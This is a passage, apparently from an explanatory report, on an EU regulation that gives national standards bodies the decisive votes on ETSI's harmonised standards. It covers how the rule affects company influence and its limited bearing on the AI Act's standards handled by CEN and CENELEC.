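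An EU regulation adopted that December, which took effect in July 2023, reserves the most important votes on such standards for national standards bodies. Only they can decide whether ETSI accepts a Commission request, which projects it starts in response, and whether it adopts, revises or withdraws the resulting standard. Companies still draft the text and can vote on ETSI's other work.

ETSI had little choice but to comply, because a European standards organisation that broke the rule could lose the right to write standards with legal force. The change removed companies' direct votes but kept their expertise available. It gives less protection against companies that join several national bodies, as some have done to influence JTC 21. It has little direct effect on the AI Act's standards, because the Commission sent its original request for them to CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies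 already held the votes.
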